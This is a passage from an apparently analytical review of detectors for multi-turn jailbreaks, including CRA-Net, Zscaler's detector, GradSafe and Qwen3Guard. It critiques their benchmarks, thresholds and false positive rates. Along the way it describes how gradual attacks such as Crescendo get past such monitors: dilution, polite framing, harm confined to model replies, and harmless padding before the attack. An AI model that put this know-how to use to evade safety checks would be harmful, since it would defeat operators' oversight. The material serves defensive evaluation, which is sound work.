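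On the 240 conversations held back for the test, the weighted sum had a ROC-AUC of 0.598, not much better than guessing. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, it flagged two-thirds of the harmless conversations. It did very well on split procedures and worn-down refusals, but its ROC-AUC on the fact-collecting conversations was 0.159, so the harmless ones usually scored higher than the attacks.

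In those conversations, the harmless users asked about historical figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, while the attackers asked about invented people. The results suggest that drift caused the low ROC-AUC, which rises to 0.678 without drift and falls to 0 without the accumulation signal. On drift alone, every harmless biography scored higher than every attack, presumably because a life story covers more topics than questions about one person's whereabouts. Mishra and colleagues blame the accumulation signal, because their software recognises more names in the replies about historical figures.

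CRA-Net replaces the sum with a recurrent network, which reads the turns in order and keeps information from earlier ones. For each turn it receives eight numbers: the three signals, the length of the reply, the position of the turn, the count of newly mentioned names, the probability that the reply is a refusal, and the score from the operator's existing one-message filter. It can therefore give drift more weight when facts are also accumulating, which a weighted sum can't do. After each turn it estimates the probability that the conversation is harmful. In the tests, the conversation's score is the highest of these estimates, so a single false alarm flags the whole conversation even if every later turn scores low.

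During training, every turn of a harmful conversation is labeled harmful, even an innocent opening. This would train the network to treat ordinary openings as signs of harm, so later turns get more weight. In an eight-turn conversation, the last turn has eight times the weight of the first.

CRA-Net reached a ROC-AUC of 0.993 on CRA-Bench and flagged only one of the 120 harmless test conversations. But the benchmark drew on just 75 sentence templates. Mishra and colleagues then had a language model write eight paraphrases of each template, and repeated the training and the test. The ROC-AUC fell to 0.829, and CRA-Net flagged 51 of the 120 harmless conversations. The network's input doesn't include the words, but it may be able to recognise a stock sentence by its nearly fixed length.

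A variant called CRA-Net DA adds a penalty during training if the kind of attack can be identified from the network's memory. This discourages shortcuts that work for only one kind of attack.

| | Weighted sum | CRA-Net | CRA-Net DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC-AUC, original wording | 0.598 | 0.993 | 0.919 |
| ROC-AUC, with paraphrases | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.919 |
| False positive rate, original wording | 66.7% | 0.8% | 29.2% |
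| False positive rate, with paraphrases | 72.5% | 42.5% | 17.5% |

Both versions do badly on kinds of attack missing from their training data. When CRA-Net was trained on two kinds and tested on the third, its ROC-AUC with paraphrases was 0.914 for worn-down refusals, but 0.161 for split procedures and 0.076 for fact-collecting. Adding two further kinds of attack to the training data raised the last two figures to 0.339 and 0.418, still worse than guessing. An operator can't fix this by lowering the threshold, because harmless conversations would mostly be flagged before the attacks.

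### The threshold and the delay

Mishra and colleagues set the threshold using a separate set of 240 harmful and harmless conversations, choosing the score that catches 90% of the harmful ones. They call this mixed calibration, but the harmless conversations don't affect the threshold. The method fixes the share of harmful conversations missed at about 10% and doesn't limit the false positive rate.

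The false positive rate on ordinary chats ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers took 1,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users chose to share, and removed any that contained unsafe keywords. With thresholds from the paraphrased benchmark, CRA-Net flagged 20.0% of these chats and CRA-Net DA flagged none. With thresholds from a larger benchmark of five kinds of attack, the retrained networks flagged 80% and 100%. For the benchmark in its original wording, the paper's text gives CRA-Net DA a false positive rate of 0%, but a table gives 60%.

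For real use, Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend the opposite, limiting false positives on ordinary chats to 1% and accepting the resulting misses. At that setting, CRA-Net caught 64% of the attacks in the larger benchmark. CRA-Net DA reportedly caught all of them without flagging any ShareGPT chats, and the researchers present this as their main result for deployment.

The result is hard to believe. The threshold for CRA-Net DA rose from 0.476 to 0.492, and recall reportedly rose from 90% to 100%. Raising the threshold can't catch more attacks, so the two recall figures can't come from the same network and the same test. Even if the 100% figure is right, raising the threshold by just 0.016 took the detector from flagging every ordinary chat to flagging none, which leaves almost no margin for users who write a little differently. The false positive rate was also measured on the same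 1,000 chats used to set the threshold.

When the detector flags a conversation, the proposed system would first warn the user or ask about the purpose of the request, then add friction or switch to a more cautious model, and end the conversation only if the risk persisted. This would make a false alarm less harmful than if the system blocked the user immediately, though an operator would still struggle to justify questioning one in five ordinary users.

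Turns-to-detection is meant to show whether a flag comes early enough to help. The reported figures appear to count the turns left in the conversation at the first flag, so a higher number means earlier detection, although elsewhere the paper treats a higher number as a delay. The natural measure would be the number of turns from the start of the attack, which CRA-Bench labels, to the first flag. On the original wording, the average was 1.83 turns for CRA-Net and 3.65 for CRA-Net DA, which puts the first flag at roughly turn 6 and turn 4 of eight. When an attacker splits up a procedure, the final turn asks the model to put the pieces together. A flag at turn 6 would come before that request but after the model had supplied some of the pieces.

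CRA-Net DA was about two turns faster, but it flagged 29.2% of the harmless conversations instead of 0.8%. Detection time means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flagged every conversation at the first turn would have the best possible detection time.

### A test that counting turns can pass

Before building CRA-Bench, Mishra and colleagues tested their signals on conversations derived from *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,400 attack dialogues. Of the 1,800 derived conversations, the 750 gradual attacks all have three user turns and the 1,050 in the comparison group all have one. Counting turns therefore separates the two groups perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 1, so the weighted sum's score of 0.9999 can't be used to judge whether it detects harm.

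The comparison group isn't harmless, since many of its conversations are direct attacks in a single message. GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model that read the full transcripts, scored only 0.659 on this collection, although it made no errors on CRA-Bench. It probably lost points for recognising the direct attacks as harmful. The 0.018 threshold that worked well on CoSafe flagged all 120 ordinary ShareGPT chats in a first trial.

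The result changed completely when Mishra and colleagues compared the 750 attacks with 132 ShareGPT chats that also had three user turns. Ordinary users change the subject more, so their chats nearly always scored higher than attacks on the weighted sum, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.083. CRA-Net had a ROC-AUC of 0.992 but flagged 45.5% of the harmless chats at a threshold described as catching 90% of attacks. With a ROC-AUC that high, a threshold that caught 90% of these attacks would flag at most about 17% of the chats, so the threshold probably came from other data.

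*PsychoPass* found the same problem in a different task, predicting which attacks would succeed. Successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones ran to the limit of eight, and the classifiers reached a ROC-AUC of 0.991. Removing the number of turns from the inputs made no difference, because the total distance the conversation had moved between topics also grows with every turn and worked equally well as a substitute. The score dropped, to between 0.65 and 0.70, only when the researchers cut all conversations to six turns.

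A partial difference in length between attacks and harmless conversations is harder to notice. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes another recurrent detector, which reads a numerical summary of each turn's text instead of hand-made signals. The paper reports an F1 of 0.84 on 210 attacks and 800 harmless conversations, compared with 0.67 for two existing guard models. The attacks had a median of seven turns and the harmless conversations a median of four, so some of that advantage could come from length. A detector that has learned to treat length as evidence of an attack will raise more false alarms as harmless conversations get longer.

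### Whether a separate layer is needed

Mishra and colleagues also tested whether CRA-Net, which was trained on artificial conversations, worked on other data. They used the same 972 conversations they had used to test the two guard models: 750 CoSafe attacks and 222 ShareGPT chats, all with three user turns. Without any training on these conversations, CRA-Net reached a ROC-AUC of 0.919 and CRA-Net DA reached 0.929, compared with 0.695 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard.

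Yu and colleagues call the attacks human-written, but explain that GPT-4 wrote most of them. They had it expand single harmful prompts into dialogues, and edited the results by hand only when GPT-4's safeguards interfered. The harmful question comes in the last turn and refers to something mentioned earlier without naming it. This tests whether a detector can work out what a pronoun refers to, which is easier than noticing a harmful procedure assembled from harmless pieces. Yu and colleagues checked 50 dialogues and found that the final question in three had changed its meaning or become less aggressive, so a few of the attacks may not be harmful.

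CRA-Net's ranking carried over to the test conversations better than its threshold did. With the threshold set on artificial conversations, it flagged 1.8% of the harmless chats but caught only 20.7% of the attacks. To catch 90%, the researchers had to set a new threshold on the test conversations, which raised the false positive rate to 16.2%. An operator with no labelled attacks from real users couldn't make that adjustment. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) examines the same problem by applying a threshold from artificial chats to WildChat.

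These results support reading the history, but they don't show that it takes a special layer to do so. Qwen3Guard is a general guard model, and Mishra and colleagues used its smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters. It beat CRA-Net without any training on CRA-Bench. On the larger benchmark, Qwen3Guard and the small version of Llama Guard 3 both had a ROC-AUC above 0.99 when they read the full transcript. Llama Guard 3's poor result on CoSafe shows that giving a guard model the history isn't always enough, but choosing a better guard model was a simpler remedy than building CRA-Net. (The paper also lists a false positive rate of 100% for Qwen3Guard at 90% recall, which can't be right, because it would limit the ROC-AUC to 0.95.)

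Mishra and colleagues accept that Qwen3Guard ranks conversations better. They argue for CRA-Net because it is faster, gives a score after every turn and explains which signal rose. The speed advantage is doubtful. CRA-Net takes 0.2 milliseconds, but computing its signals takes 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1,743 milliseconds per turn in a 128-turn one. Llama Guard 3 processed a whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. They report that Qwen3Guard takes about 1.2 seconds per conversation, but the table of timings they cite has no entry for it. An operator can also get a score after every turn from a guard model by running it again each time. The explanations help a reviewer who has to decide whether a flag was wrong, provided that the signals measure what their names suggest.

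*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) provides better evidence for the value of history because it tests a detector on the same conversations with and without it. The detector flags a conversation if any turn reaches the threshold. When it saw only the current message, it flagged 51.2% of the harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of the harmful ones. When it also saw all the user's earlier messages, these rates fell to 22.0% and 4.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 224 conversations, and a 22% false positive rate is still far too high for ordinary traffic. But the results show that context can help a detector recognize harmless messages as well as harmful ones.

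### How Zscaler's detector reads a conversation

Zscaler's detector works from the text, without predefined signals. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can read a conversation as one long text and compare every token with every other, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. For 24 messages of 256 tokens each, it would make about 37.7 million comparisons per layer, compared with about 1.6 million if it read each message separately.

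The detector therefore works in two stages, as *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* describes. In the first, an existing multilingual language model reads each message separately, with a marker showing whether the user or the chatbot wrote it. The model produces one list of numbers that summarises the message and another for each token.

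In the second stage, a smaller conversation module compares the summaries, taking into account the author and order of the messages. This can reveal, for example, that a user has returned to a topic the model refused to discuss several messages earlier. The module can also look up individual words in any message, in case a summary has left out an important phrase. Both steps use attention, which weights inputs according to their content. The detector then combines the results into one probability for the whole conversation.

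The researchers removed parts of the module to find out what each contributed:

| Version | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.62% |
| Looking up words only | 78.3% | 2.96% |
| Comparing summaries only | 90.8% | 5.08% |
| Comparing summaries and looking up words | 92.1% | 2.82% |

The plain average suffers from dilution, as Corll's weighted average did, and misses almost a quarter of the attacks. Comparing the summaries catches most of those but raises more false alarms. The researchers explain that this version responds to the pattern of an escalating conversation, which ordinary step-by-step instructions share. Looking up the words lowers the false positive rate by 2.26 percentage points, so about 185 fewer harmless conversations were flagged in the test, and slightly improves recall. That reduction is much larger than the differences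 among versions with one to five layers, whose false positive rates ranged from 2.55% to 2.98%.

### What the 2.8% covers

The main test used 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were harmful and 8,182 harmless. At a threshold of 0.5, Zscaler's detector had a recall of 92.1%, a precision of 95.9%, an F1 of 0.9394 and a false positive rate of 2.8%. It missed about 465 attacks and raised about 230 false alarms. The strongest competitor, Anthropic's general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7, had a recall of 78.3% and a false positive rate of 5.8%, or about 1,270 missed attacks and 475 false alarms.

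In the paper, Opus 4.7 has an F1 of 0.8691, but its reported precision of 90.6% and recall of 78.3% give an F1 of 0.840. If those rates are correct, the lead over Opus 4.7 is about 0.10 rather than the reported 0.07.

All four authors work for Zscaler, and they assembled the test. They trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, many from the same sources as the test, whereas Opus 4.7 had no such preparation. They removed exact copies and conversations that shared an opening or closing user message, but the training and test conversations could still share a style. Language models generated about 55% of the attacks in the test, and the training data included the same strategies. The paper therefore goes too far in calling the test out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. The comparison does show that a specialised detector can beat a much larger general model on familiar kinds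 of attack.

The harmless conversations are also less natural than the paper suggests. The largest source, UltraChat, with 2,937 conversations, is synthetic according to the paper's appendix, although the text describes the harmless conversations as coming mostly from "five real-world dialogue corpora". Real chats from WildChat and ShareGPT make up 3,466 of the 8,182 harmless conversations, or 42%. Another 1,246 are artificial conversations that resemble attacks, such as long chats, polite follow-up questions and discussions of security testing, and 192 come from an existing set of harmless conversations on sensitive subjects.

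Including such difficult cases makes the test more demanding than one with ordinary chats alone, but the paper reports only one false positive rate, 2.8%, for the whole mixture. If all the false alarms fell on the 1,438 difficult conversations, the rate would be 16% there and zero elsewhere, so a security student would be wrongly flagged far more often than somebody asking about recipes. If the errors were spread evenly, both would face the same 2.8% rate.

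The detector may also use length as a shortcut. The researchers included 278 long harmless conversations to guard against this, but they don't report how well length alone would separate attacks from harmless conversations. They found that the detector gives more attention to late messages in attacks than in harmless conversations, up to 16 times as much at the 21st message, and concluded that it had learned to recognise escalation. If the attacks in that sample were longer on average, the same pattern would appear even if the detector couldn't recognise escalation.

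Some of the detector's errors come from a mismatch between what it reads and how conversations are labeled. It reads a conversation up to the latest user message, before the model replies, but a conversation in the training data counts as harmful only if the model provided something harmful. If one model complied and another refused, two conversations can be identical up to that message but have different labels, so no detector that stops there could classify both correctly.

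The detector keeps only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 exchanges between the user and the chatbot. An innocent remark that raises suspicion can affect the score only until it drops out of those messages, whereas a two-category match in Parapet does not drop out. The detector also loses the start of a slow attack.

The 0.5 threshold suits a training set that was about half harmful. If only one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, precision would fall from 95.9% to about 0.3% at the same error rates.

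## The GradSafe experiment, where more context made detection worse

CRA-Net and Zscaler's detector both depend on the earlier turns of a conversation. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues tested whether those turns also help a detector called GradSafe. GradSafe did best when it scored each user message alone, and it got worse as the researchers added earlier messages. It also looked far better when the harmless test conversations were written by a language model than when they were real.

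### Reading the gradient instead of the text

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) measures how the chatbot's own parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would have to change for it to comply with a prompt. The method pairs the prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would affect the probability of that reply. Safety training teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, so making it say "Sure" to one works against that training. Xie and colleagues conjectured that this would involve the same parameters for every harmful request.

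GradSafe finds those parameters using only two harmful and two harmless prompts. It cuts the gradients into about 2.5 million slices and keeps the slices where the harmful prompts' gradients resemble each other but not those of the harmless prompts. It then averages the harmful prompts' gradients on these slices and stores the result as the unsafe direction. A new prompt's score is the cosine similarity between its gradient and that direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

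GradSafe raised a fair number of false alarms even on single prompts. XSTest, one of the original tests, has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound alarming. GradSafe caught 95% of the harmful prompts, but its precision of 85.6% implies about 32 false alarms, or 13% of the harmless prompts. GradSafe also failed on a version of Llama 2 without safety training, which supports the explanation that the gradient reflects that training.

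### Sliding a window over the conversation

Sheta and colleagues kept this scoring rule and changed only the text that GradSafe scores. They removed the chatbot's replies and joined consecutive user turns into one text, called a window. With a three-turn window, GradSafe scores turns 1 to 3, then 2 to 4, and so on, and the conversation gets the highest of these scores. With a one-turn window, it scores each message alone. In the full-history version, it scores all the user turns as a single text.

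The experiment used four sets of conversations:

- 537 multi-turn attacks written by people, from a public collection called MHJ.
- 2,000 WildChat conversations, which the researchers counted as harmless. They left out one-turn chats and matched the lengths to those of the human-written attacks.
- 183 synthetic harmless conversations, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro covered topics such as cooking and travel. Most have two turns.
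- 149 Crescendo attacks that a language model carried out automatically against Llama 3.1 8B, all of them successful. They average 3.1 user turns.

In the main experiments, the researchers computed the gradients on Llama 3.1 8B. They then repeated the test of the human-written attacks using Qwen2.5-7B and an unsafe direction computed for that model.

### Harmless chats that were too easy

With a three-turn window, GradSafe separated the human-written attacks from the synthetic chats almost perfectly, with a ROC-AUC of 0.98, but its ROC-AUC against WildChat was 0.76.

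The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the synthetic test, where it flagged 16 of the 183 harmless chats (8.7%). On WildChat, the same threshold flagged 1,817 of 2,000 harmless chats (90.9%). The reported F1 implies that it caught about 525 of the 537 attacks, so about 22.4% of its flags in the WildChat test were correct. If it had flagged every conversation, 21.2% would have been correct.

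Length explains some of the gap. The highest score decides the result, so a two-turn chat has fewer chances to score high by accident than a ten-turn one. But the full-history version gives every conversation just one score, and its ROC-AUC fell almost as far, from 0.98 to 0.74, so the content must matter too. Real users write role-play, paste in technical instructions and discuss upsetting subjects, none of which appear in Gemini's chats about travel.

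Some of the flags counted as GradSafe's false positives are probably correct, because some of the WildChat conversations aren't harmless. When Sheta and colleagues checked the sample by hand, they found jailbreak templates (ready-made texts for getting round a model's safeguards) and kept them as part of real traffic. Zhao and colleagues found nearly 10,000 uses of seven well-known jailbreak prompts in WildChat as a whole. They also checked turns that only one of their two toxicity detectors had flagged, and judged most of them toxic.

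Harmful conversations counted as benign can't explain most of the false positives at the synthetic threshold. Even if 500 of the 2,000 conversations were harmful and GradSafe had flagged all of them, it would still have flagged 88% of the rest. The labels matter more at a stricter threshold. When the researchers limited the false positive rate to 10%, one-turn scoring caught 51% of the attacks and flagged 200 WildChat conversations. A good share of those 200 could be real jailbreak attempts.

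Taken at face value, those rates are far from usable. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, about 0.05% of the flags would be correct.

### Why longer windows did worse

The table gives the ROC-AUC for each window, always against the same WildChat conversations.

| User turns scored together | Llama 3.1, human-written attacks | Llama 3.1, Crescendo | Qwen2.5, human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
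| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| Full history | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

On Llama 3.1, the one-turn window was best for the human-written attacks, and its lead over the three-turn window is too large to be chance. At a 10% false positive rate, full-history scoring caught only 32% of these attacks, compared with 51% for one-turn scoring. The one-turn window also did better in long conversations. For those with seven or more user turns, its ROC-AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.74 for the full history.

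Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution. Suppose a harmful message scores 0.5 alone, and each harmless message adds a gradient as large as the harmful one's but unrelated to the unsafe direction and to the other messages' gradients. If the gradients added up, which is only roughly true of a real model, two harmless messages would lower the score to 0.29 and nine would lower it to 0.16, so it might no longer stand out.

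The window test fits this explanation but doesn't measure dilution separately from length. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured the two separately in *LongGuard*. They put short harmful texts into harmless Wikipedia passages and ran 15 guard-model configurations on the result. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points. In a control test, they filled the same space with copies of the harmful text, which added length without dilution. Recall then fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a fall from 76% to 25% with harmless filler, so length alone reduced recall, but dilution reduced it more.

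The effect also occurs with filler other than encyclopedia articles. With filler from WildChat, the average recall of six guard models fell from 69% to 27%. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) also found that Llama 3 became worse at picking out a fixed number of harmful sentences as the number of harmless ones grew.

Dilution can also reduce false positives. In the Wikipedia test, Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 66% to 15%, and its false positive rate fell from 7.9% to 1.8%. For an operator, the effect is much like raising the threshold as the conversation grows. Several other models in the test showed the same pattern, though a few produced more unreadable answers on long texts, which Chen and colleagues counted as errors.

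In both studies, dilution weakens a signal found in one place. Chen and colleagues inserted texts that were harmful on their own, and the good one-turn results suggest many of the human-written attacks also contain a revealing message. If the harm lies only in the combination of several turns, scoring each turn alone would avoid dilution but would also remove the evidence of harm.

On Qwen2.5, the full history scored highest, at 0.591, although it should have scored lowest if dilution were the main influence. This is only weak evidence that history helps GradSafe, because the confidence intervals for full-history and one-turn scoring overlap. At a 10% false positive rate, one-turn scoring caught more attacks (14.5%) than the full history did (9.7%), and flagging conversations at random would have caught 10%. The unsafe direction barely worked on Qwen2.5, so there was little signal to dilute.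 The advantage of short windows rests on one other model.

### What the user's messages leave out

Against the Crescendo attacks, GradSafe did no better than guessing with one-turn windows and worse than guessing with longer ones. With three-turn windows, an ordinary chat scored higher than an attack about 70% of the time. An operator couldn't fix this by reversing the scores, because GradSafe would then rank the human-written attacks below ordinary chats.

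Sheta and colleagues looked at the successful attacks to find out why. The messages are formal and polite, and usually open with a question about history, fiction or policy. They then narrow the subject until the chatbot supplies the harmful material in its replies, which GradSafe is never given. Ordinary users are often blunter or more emotional, so their messages can resemble the stored unsafe direction more closely than an attacker's do.

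The way the attacks were made probably contributed. The attack software could backtrack up to ten times per attempt, so the remaining messages tend to be ones that Llama 3.1 didn't refuse. GradSafe relies on the same model's safety training, which these messages had already got past. The WildChat sample also matches the lengths of the human-written attacks rather than the shorter Crescendo ones, which gives the harmless chats more chances of a high score. This length mismatch can't be the whole reason, because full-history scoring has no such bias and still reached only 0.316.

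Sheta and colleagues left out the model's replies because they wanted to stop an attack before the model writes anything harmful. That is a good reason not to wait for the next reply, but a detector can still read the earlier ones and act in time, as Zscaler's does. Crescendo builds on those earlier replies, so the user's messages may make little sense without them. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also check the new reply while the model is writing it.

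The missing replies also make the study a poor test of Llama Guard. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version, which was designed to read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and judge either side's messages against a list of harm categories. But Sheta and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on the user turns alone. With three-turn windows, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.45 on the human-written attacks and 0.15 on Crescendo. Its best F1 on the human-written attacks was 0.349, the same as flagging every conversation would give.

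They treat this as a mismatch between the tool and the task rather than a general weakness of Llama Guard, which is fair. The choice of harmless chats may have lowered the scores further. Sexual content is one of the categories Inan and colleagues listed, and it accounts for 88.5% of the WildChat user turns that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic. Llama Guard may therefore have been right to flag some chats counted as harmless. Mishra and colleagues used ShareGPT chats as their harmless sample and measured a ROC-AUC of 0.695 for the same guard model. According to Zhao and colleagues, OpenAI's tool flags 0.16% of user turns in ShareGPT and 6.05% in WildChat. The two tests also used different attacks, so the harmless chats can't explain the whole difference.

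### Better ways to use the history

The experiment tested one way of using history, joining the messages into a single text and comparing it with a direction learned from single prompts. Sheta and colleagues don't conclude that context is useless, and other evidence suggests it can help. *SoK* (2025), a review of jailbreak guardrails, found that the ones using dialogue history tend to raise fewer false alarms. Unlike GradSafe, CRA-Net and Zscaler's detector learn from whole conversations how to combine the turns.

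The method of combination can matter a lot. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. They trained the probes on short texts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts that were mostly computer code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

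| How the probe combines its scores | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (the version with most false alarms) | 0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging over the whole text dilutes the signal so much that the probe misses nearly every attack. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution, but a text that long contains many harmless tokens that could score high. How often this causes a false alarm depends on the rest of the probe's design and its training, since another probe that used the highest-scoring tokens flagged only 1.9% of the ordinary prompts. The short average helps prevent these false alarms because scores have to stay high over several tokens, and the rest of the text can't dilute them. In a separate test on multi-turn chats,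 however, the probe that uses the short average still missed 26% of attacks that escalated gradually and flagged 11.5% of harmless discussions about security.

Chen and colleagues took a similar approach with guard models. They split long texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole text if the model flagged any piece. With WildChat filler, a version that adapts to the text's length raised the average F1 from 47% to 71%. But each piece is another chance for a false alarm, and splitting a text could separate the steps of a gradual attack.

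Sheta and colleagues also tried to fix GradSafe. They subtracted the effect of the earlier context, removed directions common in harmless chats, and built a new unsafe direction from multi-turn attacks. None of these changes did better than the plain three-turn window.

The paper recommends choosing the threshold separately for each model, using real harmless conversations from the service where the detector will run. When the Llama threshold was applied to Qwen2.5, the detector flagged 83% of the WildChat conversations with one-turn windows and 39% with the full history. The operator should also check the window size for each model and test the detector on several kinds of attack, since good results on human-written attacks did not predict results on Crescendo.

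They also recommend thresholds that account for conversation length, or at least audits of long conversations, because dilution lowers the score of a long attack when GradSafe reads the full history. The threshold for long conversations should therefore be lower in that setup. One-turn scoring may need a higher threshold for long conversations, because every extra message is another chance of a false alarm. However, an attacker could then get more lenient treatment by chatting harmlessly for a while first.

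## Qwen3Guard, which lets the operator choose a strict or loose setting

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, comes with a strict setting and a loose one, whereas an operator who uses GradSafe has to find a threshold by testing. The strict setting flags more than the loose one, so the operator chooses whether to accept more false positives or more false negatives.

### Three labels

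Qwen3Guard labels each prompt or reply "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial" (Haiquan Zhao, Chenhan Yuan, Fei Huang and colleagues, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). The first two labels are for content that would be safe or unsafe in most situations. "Controversial" is for content whose harmfulness depends on the context, or that different applications may classify differently. The strict setting counts controversial content as unsafe, and the loose setting counts it as safe.

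The two settings work like thresholds on one scale. The strict setting flags everything the loose one flags, plus content labeled controversial. Switching to strict therefore can't lower recall or the false positive rate, and it usually raises both.

The argument for leaving this choice to the operator is that services have different rules. A homework helper for children may need to block a murder scene that a writing tool should allow. Qwen argues on its website that guard models with only two labels struggle to match datasets with different standards. *Lattice* (2026) describes another guardrail that lets the operator decide, by weighting either precision or recall twice as heavily as the other.

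### Where "controversial" comes from

The training data contained few controversial examples, so the Qwen team used disagreement between models to find more. They had noticed that the mix of safe and unsafe examples affects how lenient a classifier becomes. When they trained it on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones, it passed some borderline items that it had flagged when trained on equal numbers.

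Qwen3Guard's developers split the data, about 1.19 million prompts and replies, into two halves. On the first half, they trained one model with extra safe examples and another with extra unsafe ones, then used both to label the second half. They labelled an example "controversial" when the two models disagreed. They then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Finally, they used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to reduce labelling errors.

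The Qwen3Guard report contradicts itself about which mix of safe and unsafe training examples produces the stricter model. In the first experiment, extra safe examples made a classifier more lenient, but the description of the procedure calls the model with extra safe examples strict. This contradiction doesn't affect the middle label, which depends only on whether the models disagree.

In practice, "controversial" marks content close to the classifier's own boundary. People may well disagree about the same content, but the procedure doesn't check whether they do. It also can't find harm that both models miss. If the classifier labels every message in a gradual attack safe, the strict setting won't catch the attack either.

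### What changes between the settings

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for the largest model (8 billion parameters) on five sets of prompts.

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 |

The Qwen team shows precision and recall only in a chart, but the F1 scores limit their possible values, because the strict setting flags everything the loose one does. On ToxicChat, which has lenient labels, precision falls from at least 71% in the loose setting to between 53% and 67% in the strict one. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, recall rises from between 61% and 73% in the loose setting to at least 84% in the strict one. All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are harmful, so F1 depends only on recall, which is 95% in the loose setting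 and 99% in the strict one.

The settings differ by at most 6.3 points on replies across seven English benchmarks, compared with up to 15.4 points on prompts. The Qwen team suggests that some people who label prompts let a borderline one through because the chatbot may still answer it safely, while others want to block it before it reaches the chatbot.

The report's headline average for English prompts, 90.0, uses whichever setting did better on each benchmark. With one setting throughout, the average would be 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose), slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, which has no such setting. Qwen3Guard's lead over PolyGuard therefore depends on choosing the right setting for each benchmark's rules.

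The middle label lets the operator move the line between safe and unsafe, but it didn't make the 4-billion-parameter model more accurate in either setting. The model averaged 85.8 on the same benchmarks when trained without the label, compared with 85.6 in the strict setting and 85.1 in the loose setting when trained with it.

### A novelist under both settings

The standard version, Qwen3Guard-Gen, reads the conversation but judges only the latest user message or the latest reply. Suppose a novelist is writing about a nurse who poisons patients, and the model gives these labels, which are invented for illustration.

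| The novelist asks | Label | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| for a plot outline | safe | passes | passes |
| how the nurse avoids suspicion | controversial | flagged | passes |
| what the doctors would notice | controversial | flagged | passes |
| for the funeral scene | safe | passes | passes |

The strict setting produces two false positives and the loose setting none. The fourth message passes under both settings because the model doesn't judge the earlier messages again. In Parapet, by contrast, a message that matched two categories would block every later request. But if the operator uses the strict setting and ends a conversation at the first flag, the conversation ends before the novelist gets to the funeral.

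An attacker could send the same first three messages and then ask for usable instructions. If the model labels that request unsafe, both settings flag it, although the strict one would already have flagged the second message. If the model labels the request controversial because of the fictional framing, only the strict setting flags it.

The better setting depends on what share of controversial messages are harmful and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose one in 500, or 0.2%, is harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging these messages is better when more than about 0.1% are harmful, so the operator should choose the strict setting. If a miss is only 100 times as bad, the cut-off is about 1%, so the loose setting is better.

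Qwen3Guard can't measure how much harm each kind of error does, or what share of the messages it labels controversial are harmful. The operator could estimate that share by having people read a random sample of those messages, but to conclude that it is below 0.1%, they would have to read about 3,000 without finding a harmful one.

### Judging a reply token by token

A second version, Qwen3Guard-Stream, classifies each token as the chatbot writes it, so the operator can stop a harmful reply partway. It has to classify each token before the rest of the sentence is written, a limitation that *FreoStream* (2026) points out for streaming guards in general. On English replies, the 8-billion-parameter model averages an F1 of 81.1 in this version and 83.9 in the standard one, again using the better setting for each benchmark.

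To train the detector, the Qwen team had to find where the harm in a reply begins. They cut each harmful reply off at every token and had several language models continue it. If at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial, another model judged whether the text so far was already harmful. The team marked the first token that passed both checks as the start of the harm. The second check prevents false positives, because a language model may write something harmful after an innocent opening. Every later token also received the harmful label, even in a harmless closing sentence, which teaches the detector to keep flagging once harm has begun.

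The detector flags a reply only when it labels two tokens in a row unsafe or controversial. The Qwen team introduced this rule to prevent spurious flags, and Anthropic's probe smooths its scores over several tokens for a similar reason. The Qwen team reports no results without the two-token rule, so the rule's effect on false positives and misses is unknown.

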